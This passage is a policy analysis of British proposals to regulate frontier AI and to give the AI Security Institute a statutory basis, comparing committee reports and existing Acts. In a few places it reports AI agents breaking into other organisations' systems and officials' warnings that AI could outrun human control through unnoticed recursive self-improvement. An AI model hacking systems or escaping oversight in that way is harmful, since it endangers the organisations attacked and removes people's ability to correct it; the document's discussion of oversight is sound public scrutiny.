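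Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body could know enough about every industry, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a law firm. Narayan had made much the same argument in February. It is a fair objection to a regulator for all AI, but a weaker one to a regulator for only the most powerful models. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at Simmons & Simmons, was more sympathetic, saying in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the report supported those who think the current patchwork of regulators is struggling to keep pace.

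Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, accused the government of lacking urgency. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* quoted him as arguing that a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late. Sobel had also introduced his own bill to prohibit "superintelligence", which he defined as an AI system capable of seriously damaging Britain's security. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further, because backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

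### The business committee's report

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November 2026, five weeks after it questioned de Zoete. In the summary, the MPs call the institute's work "invaluable" and attribute it to companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent. They want the government to protect and strengthen both.

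They also say that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public authorities disagree about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's releases of Mythos, Fable and Mythos 5.1 earlier in the year confirmed these limits.

The report identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee wants developers of "designated high-risk systems" to prove their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. It also wants these systems reassessed if their abilities, safeguards or uses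 change materially.

The institute could be one of these evaluators. The MPs probably had private firms in mind too, since they hope Britain can build an export industry in AI testing. Competing with such firms would be a considerable change for the institute, which has had few rivals in Britain. It might end up checking the work of commercial testers as well as testing models itself.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was less specific about staff and money. It wrote that Britain must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise in the most advanced AI, and that the government cannot manage AI safety without people with the right skills. But none of the ten gaps concerns the institute's budget or pay, and the summary proposes no sum. This is a little surprising, because DSIT had planned to cut the institute's annual allocation, and a new regulator would want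 to hire many of the same people.

### Why the committee wants a separate regulator

The MPs' case for a new regulator depends on separating three jobs. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the country should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would make companies comply. SCL reports that the regulator could order independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

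Suppose ministers had decided that no company may release a model that gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, and the institute finds that a new model does so. At present, the institute can tell the company and the minister, but it cannot block the release. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could forbid it, and the company would know who had set the limit and whom to challenge. The institute's scientists would not have to decide whether a business could sell its product, which is not the job they were hired to do.

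The plan may also help preserve the cooperation that the committee values. Companies might be less open with researchers who could ban their products, though they might be just as cautious if they knew the researchers would pass everything to a regulator.

Leaving the institute in the Cabinet Office weakens the plan, because the ministers who set the limits would also control the organisation supplying the evidence for them. The committee wrote that the government should make these decisions "accountable to Parliament", but its summary does not propose that the institute report to Parliament or have a right to publish its evidence.

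### How the question changed

In January 2025, ministers told the science committee that AI needed its own legislation, which they would use to put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). By late 2026, the committees were mainly asking for a different organisation with legal powers.

| Proposal | What an Act would create | Powers over companies | Role of the institute |
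|---|---|---|---|
| Government, January 2025 | The institute as a statutory body | Separate binding rules for a few developers, on which ministers would consult | Leads voluntary work with developers |
| Human rights committee, September 2026 | One independent oversight body for all AI | Codes of practice, transparency requirements, testing before sale and sanctions | Not stated in its press notice |
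| Business committee, November 2026 | A regulator for high-risk AI, separate from the institute | Can require verification, pause training, block a release or suspend a service | Gives technical evidence but does not enforce |

The change most likely happened because MPs had much clearer evidence of one problem than of the other. They had seen AI agents break into other organisations' systems and had heard the institute's director admit that he could not stop a dangerous release, but nobody had shown them a test result that a minister had suppressed. If Parliament could fix only one of these problems, a power to stop dangerous models would probably do more for public safety than a new legal status for 200 researchers.

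A regulator would make the institute's independence more important. If a minister persuaded the institute to soften a finding today, the public would be misinformed, but no legal decision would depend on that finding. Once a regulator relied on the institute's evidence, the same pressure could affect the decision on whether a model went on sale. Ministers could accept all ten points in *Guardrails for Growth* and still rename the institute, narrow its work or close it by announcement.

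### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. The transcript lists Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel among the 15 MPs present. A cyber-attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the previous Friday, and Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He told the chair, Dame Meg Hillier, that he had "something significant to say about AI", and he got the opportunity to say it when Byrne questioned him a few minutes later.

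Burnham answered by reading two passages from a letter the institute's directors had sent him the day before. In the first, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was their warning that AI might outrun human control.

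The four-page letter is blunter about safety than the passages Burnham read out. The Straits Times quoted the directors as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If they are right, a government that waits for clear proof before acting may get that proof too late.

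The institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, so it is hard to know how many of these attacks were serious.

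He then proposed four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. AI should be a force for good and should be kept away from people who would misuse it.

Byrne was pleased, and told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. The two do overlap somewhat on incident reporting and independent checks. But the principles do not specify who would intervene when AI goes wrong, and none of them mentions a regulator. Burnham also did not say whether the experts inside the companies would come from the institute. If they did, MPs would have good reason to ask how long a researcher could work alongside a company's staff and still judge its models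 impartially.

Byrne next asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), that he had spoken directly to leading people at the AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them wanted governments to intervene because they were worried about the pace. He may well be right that they are worried, but that does not necessarily mean they have agreed to let anyone see the redacted evidence.

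### The Cabinet committee and the institute's new tasks

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street said its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who decide on behalf of the whole Cabinet. They are not committees of Parliament, and ministers normally keep their papers secret. The new committee should help departments agree on a policy, which they must do before introducing a bill, but MPs will find it harder to learn what the institute advised and which minister disagreed.

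Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The standards are non-binding and intended for discussion. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit in Manchester, which will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He told MPs that the world could not wait until then to act.

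The institute's researchers are well qualified to say what a good test looks like, but drafting a standard also means judging how much risk is tolerable, which Byrne's committee had just said was a job for ministers. The institute may also have to test models against standards it wrote itself at the request of a prime minister who wants other countries to adopt them. Downing Street announced no plan for MPs to examine the drafts. A select committee could call for evidence on them once they appear, as the business committee has already done on a possible global convention.

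Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Two weeks earlier, Byrne's committee had argued for making such evaluation compulsory. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies Burnham addressed, had also proposed in a November essay that AI legislation should cover testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

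He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. King Charles was due to host another session on AI at the palace that Friday. Private conversations like these may be the quickest way to get the companies to cooperate, but Parliament has no record of what anyone promised in them.

### When the prime minister decides what to publish

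Civil servants' advice to ministers is normally private, and de Zoete and Burnikell could not properly have released their letter against Burnham's wishes. He had it published in full, so MPs could check that he had quoted it fairly. Burnham (2026) also wrote to the committee himself, and his two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* was on the government website by the same evening.

This was more openness than earlier ministers had shown about the institute's advice. But MPs still do not know whether its directors sent Starmer a similar warning in the spring, or what they have told Burnham about the case for a law. The prime minister chooses which letters to release, so the published ones are not a fair sample of what the institute has said, and the absence of a published warning next year would not mean that the directors had stopped worrying.

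If they wrote to Burnham in the summer of 2027 that the draft Manchester Compact was too weak to deal with the dangers they described in November, he would have strong diplomatic reasons to keep the letter private until after the summit, and no rule would require him to publish it. If an MP asked whether the letter existed, a minister could decline to comment on official advice.

The November letter was dated Sunday, and by Monday afternoon Downing Street had four principles, a Cabinet committee and a press statement ready to accompany it. Burnham told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. It is hard to believe that the letter surprised him, and quite possibly somebody in his office asked for it. That would not be improper, and the directors' repeated statements of uncertainty do not seem written for a politician to use. But officials who expect a prime minister to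 read their advice aloud may start to write it with that in mind.

The usual case for keeping officials' advice private applies to these letters, but they are also Parliament's only regular source for the institute's views. The institute publishes plenty of research, on subjects such as how quickly models are learning to hack, but MPs cannot learn from it what the directors think the government should do.

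### Replies and the missing bill

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, but it does not appear to have published one. The reply was 16 days late when Burnham appeared before Sobel on 30 November. The reply to *Guardrails for Growth* is due by 18 January 2027 under the usual two-month target. Byrne's committee also wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months of its report, and warned them not to let seeking an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

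Ministers have not promised an AI bill either. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for a bill. Byrne had written to him a week earlier, apparently believing that Narayan had written to Cabinet colleagues about regulating AI. Narayan said he had not, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times as an account of the government's approach.

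The range of options may not be quite full. Mondaq reported in September that the government had rejected a "kill switch", a way to switch off an AI model in an emergency. This suggests that ministers were wary of giving a regulator the power to order a company to stop, though it does not rule that out.

The only legislation in the 10 Downing Street statement of 30 November was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It will tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill should help after an attack like the one on the DWP, although the government promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. Byrne's committee asked for a duty on AI developers to report when their own models misbehave, but the statement does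 not mention one.

The Budget provided £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Downing Street did not say how much would go to the institute. DSIT had already allocated more than £200 million to the institute alone for the four years to 2030, so that allocation and the Spending Review figure must cover different things. Until ministers publish a breakdown, MPs cannot tell whether the planned cut to the institute's budget still stands.

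Byrne's committee wants its AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to begin before spring 2027. The January reply should therefore show whether ministers intend to include such a bill in the next King's Speech. Even a clear commitment might not lead to a bill, given what happened to the legislation ministers promised in January 2025.

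## What an Act could contain: the options compared

Before drafting an AI bill, ministers would have to decide what kind of body the institute should be. It could stay inside a department, become an executive agency, become an arm's-length body under its own Act, or stay as it is while Parliament creates a separate regulator. The arm's-length body and the regulator would need an Act, but ministers could set up an executive agency without one.

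| | Inside a department (now) | Executive agency | Arm's-length body under an Act | Research body beside a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | The department, under civil service rules; the minister picks the chair | The department, under civil service rules | Whoever the Act names, on grounds the Act can limit | As now for the institute; the bill would settle it for the regulator |
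| Who sets the remit | The minister, by announcement | The minister, normally in a published framework document | Parliament, in the Act | The minister for the institute, Parliament for the regulator |
| Who audits it | The NAO, as a small part of the department's accounts | The NAO, in separate accounts | The NAO, in separate accounts | The NAO, with separate accounts for the regulator only |
| What goes before Parliament | The department's annual report and accounts | The agency's own annual report and accounts | Whatever the Act requires | The department's report, and the regulator's own |
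| Powers over companies | None | None, unless an Act gives the minister powers for the agency to use | None, unless the Act adds them | None for the institute; the regulator could demand evidence and stop a release |

Turning the institute into an agency would mostly improve financial scrutiny, because its separate accounts would get a closer audit. The minister would still write its remit, and a later minister could merge the agency back into the department without asking Parliament.

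### Three Acts that Parliament could borrow from

Three existing Acts contain most of the clauses that an independent institute would need. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA, which funds research. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave a legal basis to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. The *Climate Change Act 2008* created the Climate Change Committee, which advises on emissions, and Schedule 1, *The Committee on Climate Change*, sets the rules on its members and staff.

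The Comptroller and Auditor General audits all three bodies. None of them can make a company do anything.

| | ARIA (2022 Act) | OBR (2011 Act) | Climate Change Committee (2008 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | The secretary of state appoints the chair. The chair appoints later chief executives, and the minister can refuse consent only on national security grounds (Sch. 1, paras 2–3) | The Chancellor appoints the chair, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee (Sch. 1, para 1) | The UK and devolved governments appoint the chair and must approve the chief executive (Sch. 1, paras 1 and 11) |
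| Dismissing the head | The minister can remove the chair on any grounds he or she "considers appropriate", and the chief executive on national security grounds (Sch. 1, paras 5–6) | The Chancellor, for listed reasons such as misconduct, and only if the Treasury Committee consents (Sch. 1, para 6) | The governments can remove the chair for long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness (Sch. 1, para 5) |
| Instructions from ministers | Binding directions on national security grounds (s. 5) | Guidance in a charter that the Commons must approve, but not on forecasting methods (ss. 1 and 6) | Binding directions, but not on the content of advice or reports (s. 42) |
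| Laid before Parliament | Annual report and audited accounts (Sch. 1, paras 14–15) | Every report under its main duty, an annual report, audited accounts, and an outside review at least every five years (s. 8; Sch. 1, paras 15–18) | A yearly progress report, the government's reply, an annual report and audited accounts (ss. 36–37; Sch. 1, paras 22–24) |
| Freedom of information | Does not apply | Applies (Sch. 1, para 27) | Applies (Sch. 1, para 33) |

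The budget office has the best protection for awkward findings. Section 5 of its Act gives it "complete discretion" over how it carries out its main duty, and section 8 requires it to publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. The Treasury only receives a copy. If the institute had the same duty and put a warning like the one of November 2026 into a formal report, MPs would receive it even if the prime minister chose not to read it out.

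Section 4A of the same Act, which Parliament added in 2024, may be even more useful. If a minister announces a large tax or spending measure without first asking the OBR for a forecast, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing. An institute Act could similarly require the institute to tell a select committee whenever a developer releases a major model that the institute has not been able to test. This duty would require no power over companies, and under it MPs would have heard about Mythos 5.1 from the institute rather than the Financial Times.

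But section 5 also forbids the OBR from considering the effects of any alternative policy. That keeps it out of party politics, but a similar rule for the institute would not suit MPs who want to know what its directors think about compulsory testing. The Climate Change Committee has more freedom. It must say each year what further progress is needed, and the secretary of state must respond to its points by 15 October. Ministers took more than seven months to answer the science committee's 2024 report, which is one reason to set a deadline in an Act.

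Under paragraph 26 of Schedule 1 to the 2008 Act, the committee need not publish anything it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. A similar provision would let the institute publish a yearly report without disclosing a company's trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. Paragraph 19 requires the committee to publish its minutes, which the institute's advisory board has not done.

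ARIA's Act is strongest in protecting the agency from abolition. Ministers cannot dissolve it by regulations until February 2032, and even then both Houses must approve. The Act is weakest on openness, because it exempts ARIA from freedom of information law. Copying that exemption in an institute Act would take away the public's existing right to request information from the institute. ARIA's founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, told MPs that its exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). ARIA follows good practice by publishing the ideas behind its programmes early and asking for comments, but it could stop doing so.

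Gur also described an arrangement the institute could adopt immediately, without an Act. ARIA set up a panel of outside experts for its research on cooling the climate. They see all the information about the projects and cannot stop any of them, but they may voice concerns in public at any time without asking permission. The institute's advisory board has no published right to do the same.

As another early step, Burnham could ask a select committee to approve the institute's next chair. The precedent is the budget office, which began after the 2010 election without a statutory basis, according to Parliament's page on the 2011 bill, and had one by the following March. Schedule 1 to the Act shows that the Chancellor obtained the Treasury Committee's consent to the chair's appointment before the office became statutory.

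### Who has proposed what

Most published proposals are about regulating companies, and they differ on whether the institute should do it. The campaign group ControlAI would make the institute the regulator, but it proposed this when DSIT still existed. The nearest equivalent now would be a regulator inside the prime minister's department, which would be hard to call independent.

ControlAI also drafted Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system. The institute would be an obvious source of advice on what counts as a precursor.

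The Ada Lovelace Institute called for a separate, dedicated regulator in a report of 13 July 2026, described in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator would be able to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the AI Security Institute has world-class technical skill, but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to anyone who can act on its findings. The business committee reached much the same position four months later.

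The Tony Blair Institute, writing before the incidents of 2026, was more cautious. It thought a frontier AI regulator "may eventually be needed", but noted that people disagreed about the timing. It raised the option of giving secretaries of state interim powers, so that a minister could order access to a model years before a regulator was ready. The drawback is that a politician would decide whether to confront a particular company, perhaps during trade talks with the company's home government.

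Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, took a broader approach in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill he introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators, and required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an "AI responsible officer". The idea still has support in the Lords, where a peer called for statutory principles, responsible officers and labelling to protect creative work in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These measures would help people whom an employer's or a bank's software treats unfairly. They would do less to address the risks from a model that can hack, and would leave the institute's position largely unchanged.

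Cavanaugh and Camilleri focus more on what the institute should do than on its legal form. They want it to support a British industry in AI assurance, meaning firms that check AI systems for customers. The institute would develop its free testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. They do not want it to become a research funder, because they fear this would overstretch its technical staff.

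Ministers have not endorsed any of these options. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### Independence and closeness to government

The case for keeping the institute inside government rests largely on its relationships. In a sympathetic account of the institute for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, Marta Granados Hernández argues that state testers can use national security information that AI companies lack. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told her that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" and built on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of Britain,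 the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A body outside government might find it harder to get such information or to work as closely with the American government.

Others see the closeness as the problem. In 2025, when the AI Security Institute took its new name and began working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that putting frontier models into national security systems carried significant risks. An institute that helps the armed forces use AI may be slow to advise them against it.

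The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the budget office is independent in its judgements even though it acts on behalf of the Crown and its staff are civil servants. Section 9 of the 2011 Act entitles it to any information held by ministers or departments that it reasonably needs. An institute set up the same way could keep its staff, their civil service status and probably their security clearances.

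The comparison is limited because the right in section 9 does not override any law that restricts disclosure, and several such laws protect intelligence. The agencies might also share less with a body that had a duty to publish, whatever exemptions the Act contained. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting the institute send secret findings to a few security-cleared parliamentarians instead of publishing them. On balance, a Crown body whose judgement the Act protects seems a better fit than ARIA's complete separation from the Crown.

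### Legal powers and goodwill

The voluntary system has had successes. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Companies also give the institute things that would be hard to specify in an Act, such as their engineers' time and versions of a model without its misuse filters. A company acting under compulsion might provide only what the law required, through its lawyers and as late as allowed.

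However, goodwill depends on circumstances. Narayan told Reuters in August that he cared about outcomes and was not "obsessing only with the mechanism" (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation if voluntary safeguards*). That position was reasonable while the mechanism worked, but weeks later the White House reportedly asked two companies to hold back new models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it took 17 days to restore access.

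Opponents of legal powers also fear that foreign developers would launch their products late in Britain, or not at all. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should be bolder and consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". That could work if companies value their British customers more than they dislike the condition. Nobody knows whether they do, and if the government guessed wrong, businesses as well as testers would lose access to the products.

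A reserve power would be a milder option. Parliament could let companies go on sharing models by agreement and allow a regulator to demand a model only after its developer had refused to share it. Companies that already cooperate would notice little difference. The institute's researchers would also stay out of enforcement, because the regulator would send the formal demand.

### Fixed duties and a fast-changing subject

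An Act that listed the subjects the institute studies would soon be out of date. In 2023 testers mostly asked chatbots questions, but by 2026 they were watching AI agents break into other people's computers. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, the government similarly suggested that "static forms of regulation" for companies might not suit where AI is going.

Parliament can change a body's statutory duties, and has changed those of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) twice in recent years, through an Act of 2024 and the Finance Act 2026. But Parliament passes a Finance Act almost every year, and small amendments to the OBR's duties can conveniently be included in it. The institute would have no such annual bill, so changes to its duties might wait years for parliamentary time.

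ARIA's Act avoids the difficulty by being very general. Section 2 lets the agency carry out or support almost any scientific research, provided it has regard to benefiting the country. An institute with functions that wide would not need permission to take up the assurance work that Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest, but it could also drop a subject that MPs cared about.

The charter for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a useful middle course, because the Act fixes the main duty and the charter sets out the detail. The Treasury must publish a draft of any change to the OBR's guidance at least 28 days before laying the new charter, which takes effect only if the Commons votes for it. With a similar charter, ministers could update the institute's priorities within a couple of months, with one vote and no new Act. The institute should probably also be free to do research on its own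 initiative, as the Climate Change Committee is, because ministers may not be the first to notice a new danger.

### Pay and hiring

People who want the institute outside the civil service are often concerned about salaries. ARIA can set its staff's pay with the secretary of state's consent (Sch. 1, para 8). The budget office needs approval for staff pay from the Minister for the Civil Service, so a body with independent judgement is not automatically free to set its own pay.

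The evidence that the institute needs more freedom is mixed. It has recruited well, although many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Bradley lists "freedom to operate" among the reasons for its success, and it has had that freedom while part of a department. ARIA's recruitment is also encouraging, with 330 applicants for chief executive in 2025, but a job running a £1 billion research agency is a weak guide to the market for people who test AI systems.

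Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. No public body, whatever its legal form, could match what the richest AI companies offer. A reputation for independence might help keep some researchers, particularly those who worry about the technology. Mint reports that staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and that many privately want governments to intervene more. A statutory duty to publish would at least assure them that their findings would be published.

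### The renaming and the slow reply under each design

In 2025 Kyle renamed the institute, and in 2026 the business committee waited two months for a meeting. Both were failures of ordinary accountability rather than emergencies, so they are a fair test of these designs.

**Inside a department.** The Institute was set up this way. Kyle needed only an announcement to rename it, and in 2026 nobody had a legal duty to answer the committee promptly.

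If the Institute had been **an executive agency**, Kyle could have done the same by rewriting the framework document. The public could have compared the old and new texts, which is a small gain. The chief executive, as an accounting officer used to dealing with Parliament, might have answered Byrne's committee sooner. But the agency would still have changed departments in July 2026, with the same confusion.

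**An arm's-length body.** The result depends on which Act the drafters copy. The remit in the Act matters more than the name, because a body can adopt a new working name without an amendment. The Climate Change Committee has done so, though the Climate Change Act 2008 still calls it the "Committee on Climate Change".

Under a version of ARIA's Act, Kyle could have tried to issue a national security direction. He would have had a respectable argument, since *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by DSIT, presented the whole change as a way of protecting national security. The independence that ARIA has in most matters would therefore have helped the institute least against this minister. Under the climate model, he could have directed the institute to put weapons and cyber-attacks first, but not to report that bias was unimportant.

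An Act like the budget office's would have made the most difference, because Kyle would have had to publish draft guidance four weeks in advance and win a Commons vote on it. He would surely have won the vote, but the Ada Lovelace Institute could have objected before the decision instead of after it.

None of the three Acts sets a deadline for answering a select committee. A statutory institute would still probably have replied faster in 2026, because it would have kept its own board and staff while the department above it changed. Under paragraph 29 of Schedule 1 to the OBR's Act, if the Treasury Committee changes its name or loses its functions to another committee, its role in the Act passes to its successor, and the Speaker settles any doubt. With a similar clause, MPs would have known by the autumn which committee was responsible for the institute. A chair who needed that committee's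 consent to be reappointed would also have had a personal reason to answer its letters.

**A research body beside a regulator.** Kyle's announcement would have been the same, since the institute's own status would not have changed. The human rights committee's regulator would still have dealt with bias. Byrne's committee would have waited just as long for the institute, but could have questioned the regulator in the meantime about incidents and access.

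### What no Act would fix

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the American order of June 2026 withdrawing Mythos and Fable from foreigners applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply with a British law requiring it to hand over those models, Anthropic would have had to break American law. The company has its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States, so it would almost certainly have obeyed the American order.

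Making access a condition of selling in Britain would not always work either. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with no British users, so there were no British sales to block.

In a July 2026 report, the science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access (quoted in Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement would be made with the people who imposed the limits. It would last only as long as the US government wanted it to, but breaking it would have diplomatic consequences that withholding a favour does not.

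The institute needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download, but if it finds something alarming, no British regulator can recall the copies. Most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, and Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Mondaq similarly says that a "kill switch" would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it.

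An Act would not protect the institute's budget. ARIA and the Climate Change Committee depend on grants that ministers can choose whether to make, and the OBR depends on whatever payments the Treasury "considers appropriate". Ministers could have planned their cut to the institute's funding under any of the four designs. A future Parliament could also repeal the Act, even if it included a clause like the one that protects ARIA until 2032, because that clause restrains only ministers.
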